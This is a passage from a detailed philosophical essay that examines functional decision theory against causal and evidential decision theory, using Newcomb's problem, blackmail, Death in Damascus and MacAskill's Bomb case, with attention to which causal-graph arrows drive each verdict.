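The terms with (1 − *p*) are identical, because if she doesn't have the lesion, the node she sets does not control her act. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that her output controls her act. If *p* is one half, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

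It is strange for an agent to be this ignorant of her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that the problem is contrived. They also point out that Eve's probabilities would be false if she lived among other EDT agents. None of them would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion.

They have another argument for treating the two problems differently, which does not mention functions. Carl would sign a contract binding him to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made her prediction, because signing would cause her to fill the box. He would refuse a contract binding him not to smoke, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because signing would do nothing for his health. So even a causal decision theorist should see that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters to decisions. This is the best reason they give for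 putting an arrow in one graph and leaving it out of the other, because anyone can check it using ordinary causes and effects.

### Transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B *after seeing that both boxes are full*. The agent sees two full boxes. Carl and Eve condition on what they see, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes.

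Fiona's observation only selects the node on which she intervenes, so her graph has one output node for seeing a full box and another for seeing an empty one:

```
output node ("full") → prediction → box B → value
output node ("full") → act → value
output node ("empty") → act
prediction → act
```

The last arrow is there because the prediction determines what Fiona will see, and therefore which of the two output nodes controls her action. Yudkowsky and Soares use Fiona's voice to explain the arrow from the "full" node to the prediction: "This procedure is being predicted by the predictor, and (maybe) implemented by my body." Her body implements the procedure only if she is shown a full box.

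After she sees a full box, she sets the "full" node to each act in turn. Let *q* now be the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees an empty one.

If the "full" node is set to "one box", the predictor is right with probability 0.99, in which case box B is full and Fiona gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and the box is empty. The "empty" node then controls her act, and she takes both boxes with probability *q*, which gets her $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10*q*.

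If the "full" node is set to "two boxes", the predictor is right with probability 0.99 and leaves the box empty. The "empty" node again gives Fiona $1,000 with probability *q*. With probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly fills the box, and Fiona takes $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $10,010 + $990*q*. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the first term as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better by at least $979,010, whatever *q* is.

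If there were no arrow from the "full" node to the prediction, Box B would be full with some fixed probability *f*, and the "full" node would control Fiona's act only when the box was full. Two-boxing would then be better by *f* × $1,000.

In this problem, though, the verdict does not depend on the arrow alone. If Fiona kept the arrow but also conditioned on seeing a full box, she would know in both scenarios that the box held $1,000,000, and she would take both boxes. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print just before their calculation includes the observation "full", but their figures follow only if she ignores it, as equation (4) requires. So a critic who dislikes one-boxing in front of a full box can object to the fixed rule about observations or to the graph, which varies from problem to problem.

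### Two kinds of blackmail

In XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter in only two cases: there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would not. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

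Eve pays. Given that she has the letter, paying would be proof that she has no termites, and refusing would be proof that she has them. Fiona refuses, and the relevant feature of her graph is an arrow that it lacks:

```
termites → letter
output node ("letter") → letter
output node ("letter") → act
letter → act
termites → value
act → value
```

No arrow runs from the output node to the termites because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "the letter doesn't affect whether she has termites", whatever kind of agent Fiona is. They leave the calculation to the reader. Let *t* be the probability of termites. If Fiona's output on seeing the letter is "pay", the letter comes only when there are no termites, so she loses $1,000,000 with probability *t* and $1,000 with probability 1 − *t*. If her output is "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability *t* and nothing otherwise. Refusing therefore saves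 her (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average.

Soares and Levinstein work through the same problem in a draft of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* and find that refusing saves a full $1,000. They subtract the payment even in cases where no letter arrives, but refusing is better on either calculation.

Even a very weak arrow from the output node to the termites would change the verdict. If an output of "pay" lowered the chance of termites by more than a tenth of a percentage point, Fiona would expect to save more than $1,000 in damage and would pay.

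Leaving out this arrow is easier to defend than leaving out the one from smoking to cancer. Soares and Levinstein note that termites are equally common among people who would pay such blackmailers and people who would not. The correlation appears only among people who have received the letter, because the termites and the agent's disposition jointly cause the letter. An observer could therefore learn from data on the whole population that the disposition and the termites are independent. In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, smoking and cancer correlate in the whole population.

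Yudkowsky and Soares draw another graph for "mechanical blackmail", where Fiona's choice depends on how reliable the predictor is. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish incriminating information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent wires her $1,000. The information incriminates the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Fiona's graph has an arrow from her output on seeing the blackmail to the blackmailer's decision. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, Fiona expects to lose $900 by being someone who refuses and $1,000 by being someone who pays. She therefore refuses, even after she has been blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but at that rate her expected loss from refusing would be only $110. They presumably mean 0.11%,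 which would make the expected loss $1,100.

If there were no arrow from Fiona's output to the blackmailer's decision, her output would not affect how often she was blackmailed. Each time, refusing would cost her $1,000,000 and paying would cost her $1,000, so she would pay, as Carl and Eve do.

### The twin and the appointment with Death

Yudkowsky and Soares draw no graph for the prisoner's dilemma between twins, but the text leaves little doubt about its shape. One output node would have arrows to both the agent's act and her twin's. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000. Without the arrow to the twin's act, the twin's probability of cooperating would be fixed, and defecting would pay $1,000 more whatever it was. The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems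 have the same structure.

The reason for the arrow is strongest here, because the twins compute the same function on the same input and so must produce the same output. But the contract that separated Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion gives the wrong answer about the twins. Binding the agent to cooperate would leave her twin as free as before to defect, so Carl would refuse to sign, just as he refuses the contract against smoking. Yet Fiona's graph needs an arrow to the twin and must not have one to the cancer. The authors thus justify the arrow to the predictor by an effect of binding oneself in advance, and the arrow to the twin by the identity of the two computations.

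Another of their examples makes this harder to systematise. Fiona would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but each visit she skips is worth $1,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if there are "no relevant differences" between today's decision and later ones, she should assume that going today means she will keep going. But she will have made new observations by next week, so next week's decision has a different output node in equation (4), and her reasoning requires some dependence between the nodes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares leave the nodes for "full" and "empty" independent of each other. This is plausible, since a full box and an empty box are relevantly different, but they decide for themselves which differences are relevant.

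Soares and Levinstein do draw a graph for a problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death decided yesterday where to go, on the basis of a perfect prediction, and she survives only if she is in the other city. She values her life at $1,000. Fiona's graph is:

```
output node → act → outcome → value
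output node → Death's location → outcome
```

If the graph includes the arrow to Death's location, she dies wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the dollar. Without the arrow, she treats Death as being in Damascus with some probability *d* that her choice does not affect. She then prefers to flee if *d* is above 0.5005 and to stay if it is below. But *d* should match how likely she thinks she is to be in Damascus, so she has the same problem as Carl: she wants to flee once she expects to stay, and to stay once she expects to flee.

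The same graph covers a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In this variant, fleeing is free, and the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin to decide where she goes. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land.

| Problem | Option | Value with the arrow to Death | Value without the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − *d*) |
| Death in Damascus | Flee | −$1 | $1,000 × *d* − $1 |
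| Random coin | Stay | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − *d*) |
| Random coin | Flee | $0 | $1,000 × *d* |
| Random coin | Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

With the arrow, Fiona buys the coin. Without it, either staying or fleeing always has an expected value of at least $500, so she turns down a 50% chance of survival to save a dollar, and is certain to die. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would do this. The example is a better argument for the arrow than Newcomb's problem, which divides people's intuitions. But Eve also buys the coin, and she doesn't need a graph to do so.

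Soares and Levinstein kept the arrow between versions of the paper but changed their reason for it. In 2017, they wrote that Death runs "a copy or near copy" of the agent's procedure. In the later draft, they add that he may instead look her up in an appointment book, and that however he predicts her, if he is reliable then "his decision will depend on the output of your decision algorithm". But reliability cannot be their general test for drawing an arrow, since in the same draft Fiona draws no arrow to a predictor who relies only on eye colour, even if 99% of people with her eye colour do as predicted.

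### Are the verdicts put in by hand?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that they evaluate agents only where "their models accurately portray the situations that they face". Someone who believes she is playing draughts when she is playing chess will play badly, but that is no criticism of how she makes decisions. On this assumption, the examples show that one rule can recommend both one-boxing and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had argued a rational agent could not consistently choose. Fiona does not work out her own graph in any of the examples. Yudkowsky and Soares, who know the problem from outside, give her a graph in which they have already decided what depends on her.

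MacAskill's charge in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is a promissory note also applies to the examples meant to motivate it. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT needs an account of subjunctive dependence "to generate a single result in a single case". He imagines that Newcomb's predictor runs an algorithm similar but not identical to the agent's. If the agent's algorithm had returned "two boxes", which it cannot do, would the predictor's have done so too? He thinks nothing could make either answer correct. If he is right, the arrow in Fiona's first graph does not represent anything.

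The charge is too strong as a claim about equation (4), which gives definite results once a graph is supplied. In the case of exact twins, it is hard to see what other graph a functional decision theorist could draw. The charge is fairer as a claim about the standard problems as philosophers state them. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, adding or removing one arrow can reverse Fiona's choice, and equation (4) gives no reason to prefer either graph.

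The natural reply is again that CDT is in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares draw Carl's graphs by hand too, and his verdicts are just as sensitive to them. If his graph had an arrow from his act to the prediction, as it might if he thought the predictor could see the future, he would one-box and expect $990,000. Nobody concludes from this that CDT has no content. An example fixes the facts so that readers can see what a theory recommends, and it is unreasonable to demand that the example also explain how the agent learned them.

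This reply justifies stipulating a graph, but the stories support Carl's graphs more fully than Fiona's. Carl's graphs record what the stories already state, that smoking does not cause cancer in the smoking lesion problem and that the predictor has already made her prediction and left in Newcomb's problem. Fiona's arrow to the prediction is not in the story, which gives the predictor's 99% success rate but not her method. Yudkowsky and Soares have to add that "We can assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent". In 2017, Soares and Levinstein presented this as an inference, arguing that an accurate predictor "must therefore run an algorithm" that correlates very highly with the agent's. In the later draft they write "We assume first" that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm in some way.

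A functional decision theorist could accept this and say that the traditional stories leave out something important. Soares and Levinstein take that view of the Murder Lesion problem, which James Joyce has discussed at length. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but makes them miss. Shooting and missing is worth −30, shooting and hitting 10, and not shooting 0. Soares and Levinstein call the case "underspecified from the point of view of the functional decision theorist", and admit that a causal decision theorist might consider it complete.

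Their treatment of Murder Lesion also gives some evidence that they do not draw whatever graph they like. They reject the obvious graph, which has an arrow from the lesion to Fiona's output node, because the output of a fixed function on a fixed input cannot depend on whether someone has a lesion. Their graph for the smoking lesion respects this constraint too. They instead suppose that the lesion affects which of two algorithms the agent runs. Each algorithm ignores FDT's advice with probability *y* and follows it otherwise. When FDT has control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so an output of "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − *y*) to expected utility, and Fiona shoots. But they describe this as "one of many possible ways" to fill in the details, and say that other ways might have other correct solutions.

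Soares and Levinstein offer two graphs for the button that kills all psychopaths, and the two graphs can lead to opposite verdicts. If an arrow runs from Fiona's output node to her being a psychopath, pressing the button would make her one, so she refrains. If being a psychopath instead influences her act without depending on her output, as the lesion does in Murder Lesion, she presses, provided she thought beforehand that she was very unlikely to be a psychopath. This seems to conflict with the claim, in a note in the later draft, that the structure of their cases "always determines a unique graph".

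Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the charge by pointing out that Fiona gets rich. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees that she will one-box and fills the box, so she leaves with the million even if the arrow in her graph is meaningless. But they also insist that the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent one-boxes. An agent who one-boxed out of habit, or because she preferred opaque boxes, would leave with the same amount. The money is therefore a reason to be a predictable one-boxer, but it doesn't support the claim that the arrow shows what depends on what.

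Soares and Levinstein suggest one way to make FDT less dependent on a single drawing. An agent who is unsure which graph is correct can give each one a probability and average the results:

```
U(a) = sum over i of  P(G_i) × (expected utility of a according to graph G_i)
```

The authors don't use this formula in their examples. In Newcomb's problem, it makes one-boxing very robust to uncertainty about the graph. Let *w* be Fiona's probability that the arrow to the prediction is correct. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the arrow is correct and worse by $1,000 if it isn't, so she should one-box as long as *w* is above about 0.1%.

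The same numbers apply to the simple version of the smoking lesion. Fiona should smoke, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, only if she is at least about 99.9% sure that the graph should have no arrow from her output node to cancer. In their example she has this certainty because they left the arrow out. An agent who had to draw the graph herself, with no method for finding such arrows or ruling them out, could easily be less sure, and would then make the same choices as Eve in both problems.

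## The Bomb case and which input the predictor simulated

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill devised a problem called Bomb as a counterexample to FDT. The verdict he attributes to FDT depends on a graph that he does not draw. In the problem, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death.

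A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. She put one there if the simulated agent took Right, and left the box empty if the simulated agent took Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she cannot gain anything later by being stubborn now.

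CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill claims that FDT recommends Left. He reasons that if the agent's function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He finds this recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT.

He also says that it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle could be stated for agents who are nearly certain.

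### Two graphs for one story

MacAskill's reasoning assumes that the simulated agent and the real one faced the same choice. But he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. Wei Dai, whose 2009 post gave rise to updateless decision theory, asked in a comment below the essay whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left or no bomb.

The answer matters to Fiona, the FDT agent, because her graph needs one output node for seeing a bomb and another for seeing none. (The note tells her nothing that the bomb does not, so the two can count as one observation.) If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the graph is:

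```
output node ("bomb") → prediction → contents of Left → value
output node ("bomb") → act → value
output node ("no bomb") → act
contents of Left → act
```

If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the arrow to the prediction starts from the other node:

```
output node ("no bomb") → prediction → contents of Left → value
output node ("no bomb") → act → value
output node ("bomb") → act
contents of Left → act
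```

The last arrow in both graphs is there for the same reason as in the problem with transparent boxes.

Let burning to death be as bad as losing *D* dollars, and let *e* be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴. Assume Fiona takes Left when she sees no bomb, since Left is then free and safe. When she sees a bomb, she intervenes on the "bomb" node without conditioning on the bomb.

Suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb. If Fiona outputs "Left" on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, and she pays nothing. With probability *e* the predictor errs and she burns, so her expected cost is *eD*. If she outputs "Right", the predictor almost certainly plants the bomb and she pays $100. With probability *e* the predictor leaves the box empty and she pays nothing, so her expected cost is (1 − *e*) × $100.

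Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw no bomb. Fiona takes Left then, so the predictor almost certainly predicts Left and leaves the box empty, whatever she would do on seeing a bomb. The "bomb" node determines her act only if the predictor errs, so her expected cost is *eD* if her output on seeing a bomb is "Left" and *e* × $100 if it is "Right".

| What the simulated agent saw | Fiona's output on seeing a bomb | What almost always happens | Expected cost |
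|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | Left | Left is empty and she pays nothing | *eD* |
| A bomb | Right | Left holds a bomb and she pays $100 | about $100 |
| No bomb | Left | Left is empty and she pays nothing | *eD* |
| No bomb | Right | Left is empty and she pays nothing | $100 × *e* |

If the simulated agent saw a bomb, Fiona takes Left unless *D* exceeds about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, she takes Right whenever *D* exceeds $100. Dai also concludes that the agent should take Right, but without using a graph. He argues that an agent who sees no bomb obviously takes Left, so a real bomb in Left means that the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion.

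So MacAskill is right about what FDT recommends on one reading of his story and wrong on the other. The story leaves out which input the predictor simulated, an ordinary fact that anyone who had watched the predictor at work could report. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, it is unclear what sort of fact would justify the arrow to the prediction. Both graphs for Bomb still assume that a simulation of Fiona computes her function, which is a separate question.

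Fiona might not know which graph is right. Soares and Levinstein suggested averaging over the candidates. Let *w* be her probability that the simulated agent saw a bomb. Left then has the lower expected cost if *w* × $100 is greater than about *eD*. If she puts the cost of burning at $10 million, *w* only has to exceed 10⁻¹⁹, so she would have to be almost certain that the simulated agent saw no bomb before she took Right.

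Doubt about whether the predictor is genuine has the opposite effect. Suppose Fiona assigns probability *u* to the predictor having been a fraud who put a bomb in Left for everyone. Then taking Left adds about *uD* to her expected cost. If *D* is again $10 million, she should take Right once *u* is above about one in 100,000, even if she is otherwise sure that the simulated agent saw a bomb. MacAskill rules out this doubt by stipulation, but nobody has met a predictor with the record he describes, and some of readers' horror at taking Left may come from their reluctance to believe in one.

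### Repairing the story

The note creates another problem. To simulate exactly what the real agent will see, the predictor must already know whether there will be a bomb, and that depends on what the simulation does. Suppose a contrarian agent takes Right when she sees no bomb and Left when she sees one. Any prediction of what she will actually do is then false. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 post, used such an agent to show that a predictor who always leaves a truthful note cannot have MacAskill's error rate for every possible agent.

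One solution is for the predictor to consider what the agent would do on one fixed input, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Elias Schmied adopts it in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), where he calls the original case underspecified and credits a comment by Stuart Armstrong for the point. In his version, "Bomb*", the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. (He also replaces the $100 cost of taking Right with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.) Bomb* corresponds to the graph with an arrow from the "bomb" node to the prediction, so Fiona takes Left and burns. The ambiguity in MacAskill's story therefore doesn't defeat his objection, because he can adopt the revised case and say that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs there.

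Schmied accepts the verdict and tries to make it seem less strange. Before meeting the predictor, the agent would have wanted to commit to Left, because this would almost certainly spare her the cleaning, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. An academic decision theorist could agree that she should keep that commitment out of loyalty to her past self, and still call it irrational as a decision. Schmied does not think this framing ultimately succeeds, but offers it as a way for the two sides to agree about what to do.

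Schmied recognises in a footnote that commitment cannot replace the graph, because an agent deciding what to commit to still needs the right counterfactuals. In MacAskill's original story, the agent would want to commit to taking Left on seeing a bomb if the simulated agent will see a bomb, and to taking Right on seeing one if the simulated agent will not.

The 2025 post assumes that the simulated agent observes the same relevant things as the real one, and so also settles on Left. MacAskill claims that an FDT agent would take Left knowing that she will burn. The post denies this, because she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. It compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in front of her holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and asking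 what she should do given tails would make no sense, since she cannot see how the coin landed.

If simulated agents have experiences, this argument has some merit. An agent disposed to take Left sees a bomb in every simulation but in only one real case in a trillion trillion, so if she sees a bomb, she should conclude that she is almost certainly simulated. But the predictor could have made the prediction without simulating her. A commenter on the post replaced the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. In that version she cannot be the predictor's simulation, but the prediction still depends on what she would do on seeing a bomb, and FDT still recommends Left. Armstrong, who is sympathetic to FDT, would take Right if he knew that the predictor had predicted Right without simulating him. He would take Left in the simulated case because he would probably be the simulation,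 whereas equation (4) requires only the arrow to the prediction.

Dai thinks that a version of MacAskill's objection succeeds even when the simulated agent sees a bomb. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether she is real or simulated, and cares only about herself. If she is simulated, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this preference, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even this selfish agent would want to commit to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that she had not done so, and that he didn't know how to show that this kind of selfishness was a mistake.

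### Rating a policy by the prior

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, disagrees that choosing Left is bizarre. He says that FDT was meant to get the highest expected utility according to the *prior*, the probability distribution that defines the decision problem before the agent observes anything. By that measure, the one case in a trillion trillion where an agent sees the bomb and still takes Left has almost no weight. Demski compares an agent who complains about that case to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) likewise stresses that someone whose theory makes her take Left almost never faces the bomb.

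MacAskill replies that the prior is the wrong standard. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and learned that he prefers hummus. He says that avocado is the best choice according to his prior, but that he should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior is used to rate policies, and a policy can specify what to do after each observation. "Take whichever you turn out to like" does better by the prior than "take avocado regardless". This is a good answer, because the outcome in the sandwich case doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after tasting something else, so the best policy by the prior agrees with ordinary updating. They differ in Bomb only because a predictor reacts to the policy.

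The commenter Vaniver offers a bet that casts doubt on Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent wins $2 if she calls a fair coin correctly and owes $1 if she does not. The other party, a good predictor, pays her only if he expects that she would pay after losing. Once she has lost, she is certain that paying would leave her $1 poorer, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays her. An agent who pays when she loses gains 50 cents per bet on average.

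MacAskill can say that this agent has a profitable disposition that sometimes leads her to act irrationally. He says this about *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. MacAskill prefers "global" causal decision theory, which uses causal consequences to assess anything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, it may be right to become the sort of person who pays, but still wrong to pay. Demski disagrees and thinks the best procedure, the best policy and the best act should agree. The bet shows only that following Guaranteed Payoffs leaves someone worse off when others can predict her, and it doesn't settle whether this counts against the principle.

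Demski also says that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's *construction* and rates agents by how well they deal with it. MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but Demski insists on including the other ways things could have gone.

His demand for a construction is reasonable, but Bomb does not meet it until someone specifies what the simulated agent saw. Demski writes as though the problem stipulates trillion-trillion-to-one odds that an agent who takes Left does better than one who takes Right. This is true if the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw no bomb, both kinds of agent almost always find Left empty, take it and pay nothing. They differ only when the predictor errs and puts a bomb in Left, and then the agent who takes Right does better. Rating policies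 by the prior would favour Right in that construction, as the calculation above does.

Demski notes that his argument about Bomb does not rely on exotic counterfactuals. The problem can be drawn as a one-player game tree that groups together situations the player cannot tell apart. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value over the whole tree. But whoever draws the tree must decide whether the simulated choice belongs in the same group as the real choice after seeing a bomb, and must treat the simulation's choice as a move by the same player. These two decisions play the same role as the arrow from the "bomb" node to the prediction in Fiona's graph.

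### Do FDT agents earn the most?

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT's winnings as the main reason to adopt it. MacAskill replies that they measure winnings in several ways without distinguishing them. Sometimes they ask how much an agent who follows FDT would get, sometimes how much an agent would get on average by following a theory if the same dilemma recurred, and sometimes what an agent would get in worlds other than her own. He thinks they usually ask which theory an agent would gain the most from following over her lifetime. He says this question is about the best decision procedure to follow, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts.

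He thinks it fails even as a claim about procedures. Which procedure earns the most depends on the world, and in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake, a parent would hope her child followed another procedure. He adds that nobody could apply any of the three theories to every choice in daily life, so the most profitable procedure would be a collection of rough rules. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument about the actual world, where academic philosophers would think him silly for adopting FDT.

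Examples that punish agents for using a particular decision theory prove little, because such examples can be constructed against any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that for each problem in which someone gives a million dollars only to CDT agents, there is a matching one in which only FDT agents get it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand.

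Schwarz asks what "depends" means in this definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box. FDT agents may do better in many fair problems on some reading, but Schwarz regards that reading as tailored to FDT. His objection also matters for the missing graph, because if "depends" means subjunctive dependence, the graph determines which problems are fair. Any test of a graph by success in fair problems would then already rely on a graph.

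Schwarz also distinguishes two ways of comparing agents. When two agents face a blackmailer, the one who pays a small sum does better than the one who refuses and is ruined. But the one who refuses may do better if the comparison also counts how often each agent gets blackmailed. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks it is somewhat better to compare how agents fare in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them, and by that test CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

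Schwarz's Procreation case shows how much the choice of test matters. A woman knows that having children would make her life miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, she might never have been born, so FDT tells her to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, but he compares only the lives of those who exist to make the choice. If policies are rated by the prior, childlessness also brings a substantial risk of never existing, which she considers worse than misery. FDT gives its answer only if her graph has an arrow from her output node to her father's decision, and she would have to draw that arrow based on a belief about how he reasoned.

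Demski's best argument that the theories are not on a par is that CDT and EDT agents would not choose their own theories. If they could pick a procedure for later problems, he says, both would prefer FDT in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This argument works well when the predictor has yet to study the agent, but it does not cover every case. A CDT agent gains nothing by switching to FDT before a prisoner's dilemma if her twin does not switch too. The argument also assumes that the FDT she would switch to has the right arrows in its graph, since without the arrow to the prediction she would still two-box.

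Parts of the claim can be tested without a logical graph. An experimenter could build many agents, half of which take Left on seeing a bomb and half of which take Right, and put them all through a fully specified version of Bomb. If the simulated agents saw a bomb, those built to take Right would pay about $100 each, and almost all of those built to take Left would pay nothing. If the simulated agents saw no bomb, both groups would almost always pay nothing, and the experimenter would need around a trillion trillion trials to expect one death.

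The experiment measures what agents with each disposition earn, but which disposition Fiona has depends on the graph she is given. If the arrow came from the wrong node, she would take Right where Left does better, and lose $100 almost every time while following equation (4) exactly. A functional decision theorist could avoid this by defining the right graph as whichever one leads to the most profitable policy. FDT agents would then earn the most by definition, so their winnings would not be evidence for the theory. They would be evidence if an independent rule supplied the graph and agents who followed it still earned the most.

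## Deciding which events depend on the agent's function

Equation (4) yields a decision once someone has drawn the graph, so the practical question is when to draw an arrow from the output node to another event. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems depend on a function when both compute it. Soares and Levinstein likewise refer to "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function" in the journal version of their paper.

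This criterion covers exact twins but not Newcomb's predictor, who has only a representation of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the representation to be a mental model, a computer simulation or "a set of notes on scratch-paper".

FDT needs to count representations too, because a realistic predictor would rarely compute exactly the agent's function. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how much a representation has to contain. If notes on scratch paper count, they could range from a long description of the agent's reasoning to the single word "Scottish".

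### A predictor who looks only at nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that relies only on nationality, in a world where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Other predictors might rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. A predictor has to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of possible predictors neither run the agent's algorithm nor represent it. With these predictors, FDT would treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend two-boxing, so it would fail to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

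The green box is a poor example because a predictor who expects the agent to be swayed by the colour has a small model of how she responds to what she sees. A commenter below the essay points out a different flaw in the nationality example. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and no English person, an English agent who takes one box gets nothing. Once she knows she is English, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and even EDT recommends taking both. The example separates the theories only if the agent does not know whether she has the trait the predictor relies on.

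A gene is a better example, because an agent could easily not know whether she has it. Bentham's Bulldog and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 essay replying to him, both discuss a predictor who checks whether the agent has a gene that correlates with two-boxing. Eve takes one box, since doing so is evidence that she lacks the gene. Fiona takes both if her graph has no arrow from her output node to the gene.

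Demski suggested to MacAskill that a functional decision theorist could accept two-boxing in such cases. Demski distinguishes *evidential* Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about what the box contains, from *functional* ones, in which the box's contents depend on her function. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, because the agent can already see the money. Demski expects some problems to be evidential but not functional, and expects that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to two-box in those. Armstrong and Vaniver also think two-boxing is right when the predictor uses only nationality, since the agent cannot affect her nationality by choosing one box.

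MacAskill replies that this gives up much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He is right if the reason to one-box is that one-boxers tend to leave rich, since they also tend to leave rich when the predictor checks a gene. But Yudkowsky and Soares use a contract to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, and whether the contract is worth signing does depend on how the predictor works. Carl would sign it before a predictor simulated him, but not before one checked his genes or his passport, because signing would change neither. A functional decision theorist can therefore one-box when the predictor runs a simulation and two-box when it checks a gene, without being arbitrary.

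Despite this suggestion, Demski says that he is "basically sympathetic" to MacAskill's concern and thinks that FDT two-boxes more often than its supporters would like. He treats such cases as requirements for a future account of logical counterfactuals. He also describes how an arrow to a nationality-based prediction might arise. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale helps explain why the agent, a Scot herself, two-boxes. If she supposes that her function returns "one box", perhaps she should suppose that those other Scots one-box too. Demski adds that a 10% shift may not be enough to change the prediction.

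With the usual payoffs, one-boxing costs the agent $1,000 and a full box is worth $1,000,000 to her, so she should one-box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the shift would change the prediction. Demski's fairy tale thus gives her a reason to one-box against a predictor who uses only nationality, while his distinction between evidential and functional problems gives her a reason to two-box. Equation (4) does not determine which of the two she should build into her graph.

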